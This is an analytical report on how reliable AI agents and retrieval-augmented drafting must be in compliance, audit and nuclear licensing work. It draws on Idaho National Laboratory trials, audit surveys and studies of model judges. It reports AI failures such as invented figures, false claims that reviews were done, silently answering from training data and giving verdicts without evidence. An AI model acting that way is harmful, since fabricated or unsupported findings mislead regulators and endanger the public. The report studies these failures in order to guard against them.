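# Reliability requirements for AI-assisted regulatory compliance and technical audit work

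## What compliance and audit work consists of, and where AI agents enter it

Regulatory compliance means following the rules that apply to an organisation and showing that it follows them. An audit is an independent check of that evidence. Both consist mostly of reading records, comparing them with a rule and writing down a conclusion. Organisations now give parts of this work to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text. They also use AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as search, databases or code. How reliable the output must be depends on which part of the work the model does and who is harmed by errors.

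### From requirement to reliance

INTOSAI's *ISSAI 100* (2025), a basic standard from the world association of state audit bodies, defines public-sector auditing as objectively gathering and weighing evidence to determine whether facts or reported information match set criteria. For example, a hospital's licence might require it to run its emergency generator for at least 30 minutes every month, at 30% or more of the generator's rated load, and to record each test.

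That licence condition is the requirement, meaning the rule, standard or licence condition against which someone judges something. The evidence is any record, measurement or observation that bears on the requirement, in this case the technician's logbook and the run times and loads that the generator's controller stores. The hospital uses the evidence to make claims, which are single statements that a reader can check as true or false. The claim "The generator ran for 34 minutes on 11 March" rests on one log entry, while "The hospital tested the generator every month last year" rests on twelve. Suppose the load column is blank in the March entry, and the controller's memory shows that the engine ran with nothing connected to it. The hospital started its generator every month but broke its licence condition in March, and a reader couldn't tell this from a summary that reads "monthly tests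 completed".

A finding is the auditor's conclusion and the reasons for it. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text, divides a traditional finding into criteria (what should be so), condition (what is so), cause and effect. For the hospital, the criterion is a loaded test each month, and the condition is that it ran one in eleven months out of twelve. The cause might be that the transfer switch was out for repair, so the technician ran the engine disconnected. The effect is that for two months nobody knew whether the generator could carry the wards. If the auditor misses the March problem, the result is a false pass, a finding that the hospital meets the requirement when it does not. Rejecting a good test because the handwriting is hard to read produces a false fail. A false fail leads to an argument and perhaps a repeat test, but a false pass has no consequences until the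 hospital loses power and needs the generator.

The hospital's facilities director then signs the yearly statement, and the auditor signs the audit report. Each is a signatory, the person or body that formally attests to a document and answers for it. The health authority that renews the licence relies on both documents and will probably never open the logbook, so it should know how much checking supports them. INTOSAI distinguishes two levels of assurance, neither of them absolute: reasonable assurance, where the auditor states outright that the subject does or does not comply in all material respects, and limited assurance, where the auditor does less work and reports only having found nothing to suggest a breach.

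### Preparer and auditor

As the preparer, the hospital asserts that it complies, and the auditor independently tests that assertion. In what INTOSAI calls an attestation engagement, the responsible party measures itself against the criteria and presents the result, and the auditor gathers evidence on that result. For example, the auditor might start from the director's signed statement and check it against the controller data. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor does the measuring, and might work through the year's raw readings without any statement from the hospital.

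An agent can work for either the preparer or the auditor. For the preparer, it could collect the twelve log entries and draft the yearly statement. For the auditor, it could query the controller and list the months that do not match the finished statement. The two agents might run on the same model and produce similar-looking text, but the preparer's agent has to reflect the records accurately, while the auditor's has to look for what the statement leaves out. Using one supplier's model on both sides can also reduce the auditor's independence somewhat.

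Regulators already use AI tools. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *How We Are Using AI*, last updated in January 2026, lists a text retrieval and generation system named SimplifAI as in use for licensing and oversight, and ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government as in pre-deployment. The commission adds that AI does not replace professional judgement. In Britain, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) from the DRCF, a forum of four regulators, mentions experiments with "monitoring agents" that verify compliance. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the British competition authority already uses agents to detect harms to consumers such as drip pricing, where fees appear one by one during a purchase.

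The accounting firm KPMG had 100 agents review the financial statements of a large company while a human team audited the same company. KPMG's UK head of audit said the agents went "deeper" than the people did, according to ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, which draws on a Financial Times report. KPMG hopes to sell AI audits, so this claim deserves some skepticism. ITPro also reports that staff had to instruct the agents, supply data from earlier audits, check the work throughout and sign off the result, and that an accountant stepped in after an agent failed on a regulatory point.

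### Who bears the error

In public-benefit settings, such as nuclear safety, transport, health care, public spending and development aid, the people who choose the software are not the ones who bear the risk of its errors. The facilities director chooses the hospital's software, but the patient on a ventilator is at risk if it records a blank logbook entry as a pass. Patients had no say in the choice and cannot see the logbook. A retailer that counts its own stock with AI, by contrast, loses money from its own miscounts and so has good reason to notice them. INTOSAI makes public bodies accountable to the people who depend on their services as well as to those who fund them. Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* reports that Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor, drew a practical consequence at INTOSAI's congress, telling delegates that governments cannot release machine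 learning systems that are "85% correct".

Four kinds of task recur in these settings. For compliance documents, an operator uses its records to show in writing how it meets each condition of a licence or safety rule, and a reviewer judges whether the evidence is good enough. In incident analysis, analysts sort reports, often thousands of them in free text, and look for shared causes. Pilots, nurses or plant workers write these reports to describe what went wrong or nearly did. Programme evaluators judge whether a publicly funded scheme, such as a vaccination campaign, achieved its aims, often by coding interviews and documents, which means labelling each relevant passage. In standards reporting, an organisation fills in a fixed list of disclosures, on emissions or working conditions for instance, and needs a record to support each figure.

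### Agents, retrieval and fabrication

An agent works in a loop. Someone gives it an instruction, such as to check whether the hospital met its generator condition last year. The model writes a request for a tool, such as a query to the maintenance database. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes another request or, once it has enough information, an answer. ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026), an accountancy body's summary of the British regulators' paper, gives workplace examples such as chaining steps across a company's systems and pulling data from several sources to monitor something critical. It also reports the regulators' view that the organisation deploying an agent stays legally responsible for compliance.

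Chaining steps adds risk because an early error can carry through to the finding. If the hospital owns two generators and the agent picks the wrong one in its first query, the finding will concern the wrong machine even if every later step is correct. As a rough guide, if each of ten steps has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 82%. Real agents don't fit this estimate exactly, because they sometimes catch their own mistakes and sometimes build on them.

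A model on its own writes from what it learned in training, which did not include the hospital's logbook. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits stored documents into passages and, in a common design, converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The software can fetch the wrong document, because a superseded version of the licence condition reads almost exactly like the current one. Even with the right passages, the model can make claims they don't support.

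A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is output that states a fact, quotation or source that does not exist or that no source supports. Language models fabricate because they produce text that is likely given the text so far. If eleven monthly log entries show loads between 38% and 45% and the March entry is blank, a model is very likely to write a figure such as "41%" for March. The invented figure looks normal, and a reviewer who spot-checks only January and June will not see it.

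### Precision, recall and kappa

Testers measure how often a system errs by scoring its answers against a reference set, a sample of cases that experts have labelled. Suppose experts have judged the records of 200 monthly generator tests from many hospitals and found that 20 tests fell short of the requirement. An agent judges the same records.

| | Experts: not met | Experts: met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
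| **Agent: not met** | 16 | 8 (false fails) | 24 |
| **Agent: met** | 4 (false passes) | 172 | 176 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the agent's alarms that were right, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of the real failures that the agent caught, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The other 20% are the false passes. Both figures depend on what the tester counts as a hit. These figures count failed tests as hits. Counting "met" verdicts instead would give a precision of 98% and a recall of 96% from the same results.

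The agent and the experts agree on 188 of the 200 records, or 94%. Much of that is easy agreement, because most records are fine and both sides mostly say so. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the formula, pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each side assigned its verdicts at random in its usual proportions. The agent returns "not met" 12% of the time and the experts 10%, so pₑ is 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. One common convention calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but this does not guarantee that the agent is safe to use. Researchers also compute kappa between two human experts to see how far people agree on the task. Kappa depends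 on the share of failures in the sample, so values from samples with very different shares are not directly comparable.

An agent that marked all of these records "met" would be 90% correct, but its recall on the unmet records and its kappa would both be zero. Margetts's 85% is too low for a public body, and even a much higher percentage would not be very informative unless the errors were split into false passes and false fails.

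### How far audit and compliance teams use AI

Most recent surveys of AI use in this field come from firms that sell something to it, and the respondents are whoever chose to answer. Two of them found that internal audit teams use AI much more for writing than for testing. Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to executives, polled 743 audit professionals by webinar and found that 60% used AI to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, 30% used it in audit testing and 12% in quality assurance reviews. In *Internal Audit's Evolution from Watchdog to Strategic Partner Reaches an AI Crossroads* (2026), a survey by Optro, which sells audit and compliance software, 66% drafted or summarised reports with generative AI and 24% automated testing and sampling. Only 145 people answered Optro's questions on AI, and about four in ten of all responses to the survey came in on the day Optro's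 own adviser invited a live audience to take part.

Help Net Security's *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet* (2026) explains that the split between testing and drafting matters because testing changes an audit's conclusions, so an omission there does more harm than a clumsy paragraph in a draft. That is fair, but Gartner's drafting category includes ratings, which are judgements.

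Adoption figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a second release, Gartner (2026) reported that 93% of audit leaders had "some level" of AI use, but only 15% of audit functions had defined, organised uses, and about half of respondents described individual, ad hoc use. Gartner also polled 161 chief audit executives in May and found that 38% had an AI strategy. Optro put routine use of generative AI at 41%, up from 25% a year earlier. A 2025 Internal Audit Foundation survey, cited on Optro's blog when the company was called AuditBoard, also found 41%, but for any use of generative AI. Some auditors may not know that they use AI. A commentator in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI?* points out that most of it arrives as features added to products they already have.

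Compliance teams started lower, with 41% using AI in 2023 and 56% in 2024, according to surveys by the trade publication Compliance Week that Appel reported in *For the first time, a majority of compliance teams using AI*. The *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) found that about 70% used it, and that about a third of organisations used AI for regulatory reporting. That survey had 193 respondents and was run by Compliance Week and konaAI, which sells compliance analytics software. In finance, ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026) found that 43% of firms used it for at least one compliance task. ACA, which sells compliance advice and software, surveyed 261 people with a non-profit professional society. In some places, checking has not kept up with use. Gaetano's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (2026) reported that 26% of executives said AI errors had reached the board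 or outside audiences.

The surveys disagree widely about the use of AI agents. Optro found routine use of autonomous agents in 8% of internal audit functions, and ACA found nearly a quarter of financial firms experimenting with them. Compliance Week and konaAI report that 52% of organisations with AI use agents. But in the same survey, 90% reported using generative tools "such as ChatGPT and Claude" and only 51% reported using large language models, which both of those tools run on. Respondents evidently defined these terms differently, so the 52% figure deserves little weight.

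State auditors are mostly at an earlier stage. Egypt's audit authority surveyed more than 60 national audit bodies, and 90% said they planned to bring AI into their audits, according to Du. *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* (Heyaca and Pallotta, 2026), an OECD working paper, draws on consultations with 15 institutions and describes a gap between pilots and large-scale operational use. Kenya's pilot, among the larger ones, reviews the financial statements of over 9,000 public entities. Du reports that tasks which used to take between half an hour and several days now take three to five seconds, but she gives no error rate.

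## Drafting safety and licensing documents from source records

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor has to show its regulator in writing that the reactor will be safe. The main document is a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and its site, analyses possible accidents and explains how the design copes with them. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent more than 250,000 hours reviewing a small reactor design from the company NuScale and went through about two million pages. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025) cites those figures in a plan for testing AI drafting at Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre.

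Much of a safety analysis report restates what engineers have already written in design descriptions, calculations and test records, so retrieval-augmented generation seems well suited to drafting it. *From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, lists three requirements for the report that ordinary prose does not have to meet. A reviewer must be able to trace every factual claim to a specific place in a source document. A value such as the rated power must be the same everywhere it appears. The report must also cover every topic that the regulator's format guide lists for each section. If two chapters give different figures for the same value, the NRC sends a request for additional information and does not issue the licence until the applicant answers. The applicant also has a legal duty to submit accurate information, whatever software wrote the draft.

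### From source files to a draft section

Two Idaho National Laboratory projects describe the drafting pipeline in detail. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release Microsoft tool for writing permit documents, while Mandelli and colleagues built their own system.

Both systems start by cutting the source documents into chunks, passages small enough to fetch one at a time. The Microsoft tool measures chunks in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The laboratory's standard setting was 1,200 tokens, or very roughly 900 English words, with the last 180 tokens of each chunk repeated at the start of the next. The overlap keeps a definition near a boundary together with the text that relies on it. Mandelli and colleagues cut at headings so that a paragraph on coolant flow stays whole,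 and they store each table and figure caption as its own chunk.

The software then indexes the chunks for search. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, or embedding, which lets a search for "primary coolant pressure" find a passage headed "reactor coolant system operating conditions". Embeddings work less well for exact identifiers, such as "10 CFR 50.46", a section of the US nuclear regulations, so Mandelli and colleagues add a keyword index, which scores chunks by the words they share with the query. They also add a knowledge graph, a database of links that records which section a chunk belongs to, what comes before and after it, which regulations it cites and which components it describes.

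For each section of the draft, their system runs both searches and merges the two ranked lists. It gives a chunk *c* the score

s(c) = Σ w / (60 + r(c) + 1)

where r(c) is the chunk's rank in one of the lists, w is that list's weight (1.0 for embeddings and 1.5 for keywords), and the sum runs over both lists. If the top rank counts as zero, a chunk that comes first by keyword and tenth by embedding scores 1.5/61 + 1/70, or about 0.0389. A chunk that comes first by embedding and tenth by keyword scores 0.0378 and lands just below it. Working with ranks avoids having to compare a keyword score with an embedding score, which use different scales.

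The system packages the best chunks with their source details and graph neighbours, and the model receives no other evidence. The model then writes one section at a time, following a prompt that staff prepared from the format guide. This keeps each task small, but the model drafts chapter 13 without access to its draft of chapter 4. If it used an old document for one chapter and a new one for the other, the report contradicts itself, so the last step has to be a check across sections.

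### Errors that retrieval leaves in

An earlier Idaho study, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025), shows how a draft can go wrong even when the system has the right documents stored. The study looked at licence amendment requests, which a plant files when it wants to change something that its licence fixes. The team took one sentence from the Farley nuclear plant's real application for a small increase in power. The sentence described a spray system that keeps pressure in the containment building below its design limit of 54 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The team then tried to recover the facts in that sentence from about 7,000 pages of plant documents.

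Four kinds of failure occurred. In one run, the search fetched an irrelevant document and the model answered "I don't know". In another, the model gave the correct 54 psig but cited a table that does not contain the figure, because the plant's own document pointed to the wrong table. In a third, the search fetched irrelevant text and the model answered from its training instead, without telling the user. In the fourth, the model invented "Minor Stationary Leak" as the meaning of an abbreviation for "main steam-line break". Three of these answers were right on the point the user had asked about, so a reader who already knew the answer would probably have accepted them.

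When the team had a model draft a full paragraph on the control rod drives, an expert found the wording mostly acceptable, but the draft gave the coolant temperature as 554.2°F when the correct figure for Farley was 541.1°F. With retrieval switched on, the model wrote 553.8°F and cited the 1974 edition of an engineering code where the plant used the 1968 edition. Both drafts also stated that someone had reviewed the design or calculated updated loads for the power increase, which nobody had done. The model had seen such statements in approved applications from other plants, where they were true, and reproduced them. This kind of fabrication deserves particular attention in compliance work because an application is partly a record of work done, and readers can't tell from the wording that a review never took place.

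These drafts came from an in-house system based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In February 2025, Mapes and colleagues also tried newer OpenAI models, asking them for the containment design pressure at six plants. One model got all six right. When the team added "in psig" to the question about one plant, the answers were wrong.

### Idaho's 2026 test chapter

In the February 2026 case study, Sinha Roy and colleagues went further and used the Microsoft tool to draft a whole chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. This was chapter 1, which gives a general description of the plant and an overview of the safety case. The analysis covered a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside a real containment building at Idaho, which the laboratory has refitted to host experimental reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat. The tool ran on gpt-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, because the US government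 cloud region that hosted the test had approval only for the gpt-4 series. The results therefore reflect an old model and unfinished software.

To see how much this mattered, the team gave two newer chatbots the same prompt for one section, on the plant's major structures. The team then scored the three versions from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| | Microsoft tool (gpt-4o) | ChatGPT (gpt-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
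|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual correctness** | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| **Technical semantics** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Completeness** | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Traceability and citation** | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Average** | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a pressure of 10 psig. Both chatbots reported this limit correctly. The Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, a figure that appears in none of the source documents and would allow nearly twice as much contaminated air to escape.

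ChatGPT scored 5 for factual correctness for a draft that omitted the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically when readings go out of range. Claude's draft described the system's voting logic and trigger conditions. Checking only for false sentences would have rated the two drafts equally.

The scores are a rough guide at best, because they cover one section and a model's output changes from run to run. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of a newer model, because the chatbots worked from documents in the chat session while the Microsoft tool fetched chunks from a database. Sinha Roy and colleagues plausibly attribute most of the gap to gpt-4o. They expected better results from gpt-5.1, the next model due on the government cloud. They also list practical reasons to prefer the Microsoft tool, including a larger document store and support for several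 people working on the same document.

Nuclear safety analysts then read the full chapter from the Microsoft tool. It described emergency core cooling systems and the use of boric acid to control the reaction, neither of which is part of this reactor's design. It gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, thirty times what the building can host. The analysts thought the model was drawing on gas-cooled reactors in general. They also found first-person remarks, leftover prompt instructions and fragments of conversations between the agents, which got into the text when the agents reached their turn limit.

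Some of the faults arose because the embedding model could not read tables or images, which held many of the design parameters, and because other values did not exist yet for the hypothetical reactor. The tool's feature for validating a whole document was not working at the time, so nothing checked one section against another. As a result, the analysts found that the chapter repeated passages and defined the same abbreviations repeatedly.

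### Chunk size and relevance threshold

Sinha Roy and colleagues also varied the retrieval settings one at a time, regenerated the section on major structures and compared the results by reading them.

| Setting | Baseline | Lower values | Higher values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chunk size** | 1,200 tokens | 300: repetitive, mostly about the reactor building. 600: densest technical detail | 2,400: reactor building passage repeated almost word for word |
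| **Overlap** | 180 tokens | 0: later structures not reliably covered | 360: opening repeated near the end |
| **Neighbouring chunks added** | 1 | 0: generic descriptions | 2: smoother, with placeholders for missing values |
| **Most chunks per document** | 4 | 1: generic, few values | 8: more detail on subsystems, but "[Facility Name]" left unfilled |
| **Minimum relevance** | 80% | 20%: plausible features not clearly tied to the sources | 100%: closer to the sources, but wind and snow loads missing |

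Chunk size mainly affected coverage. With 300-token chunks, the draft covered the reactor building in depth but included little about cooling or auxiliary buildings. The 600-token version had the most standards, document numbers and design values, while the 1,200-token version covered all the structures in less depth. A team that needs both detail and breadth could use different chunk sizes for different sections.

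The relevance threshold, the score a chunk must reach before it is passed to the model, most directly affects fabrication. At 20%, the draft included decontamination facilities and secondary control centres, which many nuclear sites have but this site's documents did not clearly support. At 100%, the draft stayed close to its sources but omitted the explicit wind and snow loads that the baseline version had included. Raising the threshold therefore reduces invented content but causes more omissions, and a reviewer who reads only the draft is more likely to notice an odd claim than a missing one.

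Copying these settings into another system would be unwise. The team repeated the runs for only one of the five settings, the number of neighbouring chunks, so some of the differences seen with the other four may be due to chance.

### The time savings

The analysts who read the AI-drafted Idaho chapter estimated that starting from it would save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. Nobody timed a team finishing the chapter against a team starting from a blank page, but Sinha Roy and colleagues later call the saving "demonstrated" in their report.

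The same number also appears in the laboratory's evaluation plan, which put the potential saving at "as much as 50%" for both drafting time and the regulator's review time but gave no measurement for either. The Department of Energy (2026) repeated that claim in March when it announced its next AI demonstration, and attributed it to a recent study. The case study does not support the claim about review time, because no regulator took part. The plan by Sinha Roy and colleagues had called for a mock review by department staff and a comparison with the approved safety analysis of the same facility, scored by experts who had not worked on the original. The February test used a newer document format, so there was no approved version to compare section by section.

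The department's demonstration used Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar. Gordian took safety documents that experts had written for the department's own approval process and turned them into chapter 5 of an NRC licence application for the same kind of generic gas-cooled reactor. It produced 208 pages in about a day. The department says this usually takes a team four to six weeks.

The comparison somewhat overstates the tool's advantage. The one day covers generating the pages but not checking and correcting them, whereas a team that spends six weeks on a chapter presumably does some of its checking along the way. The source documents were also already in good order. In Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), a department spokesperson said an expert who reviewed the result found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first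 version that others will revise. Such a draft is useful to have after a day, but the assessment is one person's opinion, passed on by an organisation that wants faster licensing, and neither the announcement nor the article gives an error count.

Experts wrote step-by-step instructions for Gordian, which the department calls "skill modules". The instructions require a citation for each statement, map one set of rules onto the other and tell the model to check its own work. According to Nuclear News, the tool was good at pointing out missing or inconsistent information, but it had trouble telling a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. For example, operators might normally keep a coolant between 700°C and 750°C when the safety analysis shows that the reactor is safe up to 800°C. A draft that gave 750°C as the safety limit would misstate the licence basis, even though the figure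 appears in a source document. The department plans to build a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, an agent that reviews drafts against NRC guidance and a scoring rubric for Gordian's output.

### The graph-based system and its safeguards

Mandelli and colleagues hold that no system can guarantee an error-free draft, so a drafting system should make its weak points visible to reviewers. They tested this approach on a live project, a new safety analysis report for the AGN-201M, a very small research reactor at Idaho State University.

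Their central device is what they call an evidence contract, a small record that the software attaches to every chunk. It contains the document's name and location, the page, the section title, the time the software read it, and a hash, which is a code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. The record stays with the chunk through every step, so a reviewer who doubts a sentence in the draft can follow its citation to the paragraph or table row it came from. A separate registry marks each document as active, superseded or reference. The software searches superseded versions only when the active ones yield too little, which reduces the risk of quoting an old licence condition.

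Before the model writes, the system checks whether it has found enough material. It compares the chunks with each topic the section must cover and counts a topic as covered if the best similarity score reaches a threshold: 0.40 for a system description, 0.35 for a parameter value, 0.30 for a design basis and 0.20 for an analysis result. Staff can see which topics have no evidence and look for the missing documents first. The scores indicate only that a chunk is about the right subject, so a passage that discusses coolant pressure without giving a figure could still pass as evidence for the pressure value.

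If the model cannot address a topic from its evidence, it is instructed to insert a gap marker, a visible note that the information is not available. For systems the reactor does not have, staff can enter a "not applicable" declaration. The software then prints a short standard statement without calling the model, so the model cannot describe an emergency cooling system that does not exist. The analysts found this error in the Microsoft draft, and such a declaration would have prevented it with little effort.

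After drafting, the software compares each sentence with all the chunks in its evidence package. If the highest similarity is below 0.30, it flags the sentence for a person to review. Optionally, a second model judges the flagged sentences. Finally, a scanner collects every value with a unit from the report and lists parameters whose values differ between sections.

The system drew on about 140 documents and covered all 53 sections of the report in around 90 minutes, at about 75 seconds for each section the model wrote. The model drafted 47 sections and inserted 201 gap markers across 28 sections. Most of the markers reflected documents that the project had not yet collected, and the team used the list to find them. The markers are probably the most useful result of the trial, because an author working by hand can write around missing information without anyone noticing.

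Three sections fell into loops, one of which ran to more than 180,000 characters. The reactor control section failed because its evidence package took up 30,499 of the 32,768 tokens the model could hold, leaving too little room for an answer. One section described the reactor's low-enriched uranium as highly enriched, and another omitted the fuel's unusual composition of uranium dioxide in polyethylene. In both cases the search had returned general NRC guidance written for other types of reactor.

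The error counts need careful reading. Mandelli and colleagues list four critical factual errors in their table of results but describe only the two sections on fuel in the text. They also give conflicting accounts of six sections on systems the reactor lacks. They first say that declaring the systems absent resolved these sections, then that the sections contained unsupported claims because nobody had entered the declarations before the first run. The second account matches the six unsupported claims in their table. The safeguard therefore depends on staff knowing in advance which systems the reactor lacks and remembering to declare them absent.

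The team adjusted the instructions and redrafted nine sections, and reported that this resolved every failure without code changes and left no unsupported claims. That count comes from the team's own review, which did not use an independent reference set. The same review found the original errors, so the final count would also omit any it missed the first time.

The scanner found three conflicts. Rated power differed between chapters 4 and 13 because one source still had the limit from before an amendment, coolant flow appeared under two different measurement conditions, and two chapters disagreed on core excess reactivity, a measure of how much the reactor could exceed a steady chain reaction. Discrepancies like these lead to NRC questions, and the team settled all three within a working day. The scanner compares values as plain text, so it would also report 500 psi and 3.45 MPa as a conflict,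 although they are the same pressure. A false alarm like this takes a reviewer a minute to resolve. A bigger limitation is that the scanner only detects errors that make two values disagree. It would miss a wrong leak rate if the report gave the rate only once or the model made the same mistake everywhere.

### Why a wrong number passes a similarity check

The 0.30 check looks like a defence against invented figures, but it is a weak one. It uses cosine similarity, the usual way of comparing two embeddings:

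cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the results. The bottom line treats each list as an arrow and divides by the lengths of both arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

In a simplified version, the sentence "The containment leak rate stays below 5,500 cc/s at 10 psig" is represented by a list with a 1 for each of its eleven words and figures. Changing 5,500 to 10,500 leaves ten of the eleven items the same, so the cosine between the two sentences is 10/11, or 0.91. To fall below 0.30, a sentence of the same length could share at most three items with the original. A draft sentence about the wrong building might score that low, but one that differs only by a wrong digit will not.

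Embedding models are not much better with numbers than a word count is. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that were identical except for the figure, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With four-digit whole numbers they did no better than guessing. The best single result was 74%, for simple decimals such as 0.8.

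Physical quantities cause similar trouble. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 models on lengths, weights, volumes and times. For the two models they examined most closely, 2.5 metres was more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look more alike as text. Across all the models, the closer of two quantities got the higher similarity in 68% of comparisons. Retraining the comparison to give more weight to the parts of the embedding that might hold the quantity helped only slightly.

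A single "not" can go undetected in the same way. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences with nearly the same meaning have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one raises it to 0.98.

None of these studies tested the Idaho system. Mandelli and colleagues do not claim that their check verifies figures. They describe their 0.30 threshold as a rule of thumb fitted to their own documents, and they worry mainly that unfamiliar vocabulary would make the check flag too many good sentences. The threshold might also not work with a different embedding model. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human similarity rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another.

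The way the safeguards are combined makes this worse, because the second model judges only the sentences that the similarity check has flagged. A sentence with a wrong number that passes the check never reaches the second model. The check also measures agreement with the chunks the search returned. If those chunks are guidance for another type of reactor, as they were for the fuel sections, a sentence about highly enriched uranium may match them closely.

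The same weakness affects research on drafting tools. Mapes and colleagues scored automatically written applications by their cosine similarity to the real one. The average scores were 0.372 and 0.373 for two retrieval methods and 0.376 without retrieval. The differences were not significant, and they concluded that retrieval does not improve drafting. But retrieval is mainly meant to supply the right plant-specific facts, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the study that cosine similarity is poor at detecting a plant-specific number. Their expert found wrong values in the control rod paragraph both with and without retrieval, which is better evidence for their conclusion than the scores.

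Ordinary code could catch the false leak rate. It would list every number in a draft sentence, look for each one in the passage the sentence cites, and report that 10,500 is not there. It would need rules for rounding and unit conversion, and it would raise false alarms over figures the writer had correctly calculated from others. It would miss the error in the coolant example, because 750°C does appear in the source document, as the top of the operating range. Catching that error requires reading the cited passage to see what the number refers to.

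## Judging whether evidence meets a requirement

An auditor's agent reaches a finding by deciding whether a requirement applies, splitting it into conditions, searching the records for evidence on each one, and applying any exceptions. The model can make a mistake at any of these steps.

### A test due every 31 days

Suppose a licence requires the operator of a research reactor to test its backup cooling pump every 31 days while the reactor is in use. The pump must deliver at least 40 litres per second. A general clause elsewhere in the licence lets the operator extend an interval by up to 25%, here to day 38, if it records the reason before the 31 days end. The log shows tests on 2 January, 1 February, 4 March and 6 April, so the gaps are 30, 31 and 33 days.

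The agent first has to establish that the reactor was in use throughout. A model might skip this step, or use the 92-day interval that the licence sets for a different pump.

It then splits the requirement into conditions on timing and flow. A model can loosen a rule by restating it. The log has one test in each calendar month, so a model that paraphrases "every 31 days" as "monthly" will miss the 33-day gap. It might also check the dates but not the flow.

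The agent needs the dates from the log and the flow readings from the test sheets as evidence. A date written "4/3" could mean 4 March or 3 April, and one of the test sheets may be a scan that the search cannot read.

The 33-day gap breaks the 31-day limit but falls within the grace period. An agent that never retrieves the general clause will return a false fail. An agent that retrieves the clause but overlooks its proviso will pass the gap without looking for the recorded reason, and this is a false pass if the operator never wrote one. The first two gaps meet the timing condition in any case, while the finding on the third depends on the file:

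| What the file holds on the 33-day gap | Finding on timing |
|---|---|
| A reason dated 2 April | Met |
| A reason dated 7 April | Not met |
| Nothing | Undetermined until someone asks the operator |

### When the evidence is missing

A prompt that offers only "met" and "not met" forces the model to give a verdict even when it has no evidence. *Operational Identity* (2026), which sets out a formal audit procedure, adds a third verdict, "indeterminate", for cases the auditor could not decide. Reporting indeterminate cases together with passes would make a system that nobody could examine appear to conform.

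Even with a third option, models sometimes decide when they should not. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested model judges on 300 claims with the relevant evidence removed and only passages written for other claims left in. A small model still decided 43 of the claims and a larger one 21. Most of these verdicts were correct, perhaps because the models already knew the answer or guessed it from the wording. In an audit, even a correct verdict is a problem if nothing in the file supports it. Only 11 of the small model's verdicts and 7 of the larger one's were "supported", the equivalent of a pass, and the rest were the equivalent of a fail.

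Omissions are a related difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes "omission blindness" in model judges that check AI-written clinical notes.

A system can also abstain too often. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced some "not enough information" verdicts to validation rules in the surrounding software, which overrode the model's own verdicts. Across ten model judges, these rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. The researchers saw the fault only when they recorded each verdict before and after validation, so an audit system should keep both.

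### Asking a model for a verdict

The simplest method is to give a model the rule and the records and ask whether the records meet the rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested whether the answers depend on the rule. They gave five open models up to 200 cases in each of 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. They deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or reversed it by changing "must" to "must not". Deleting the rule changed the verdict in only 5.3% of cases, swapping it in 8.2% and reversing it in 7.0%. The four general-purpose models were right in 90% to 92% of cases with the rule, and their accuracy without it was within four percentage points of that.

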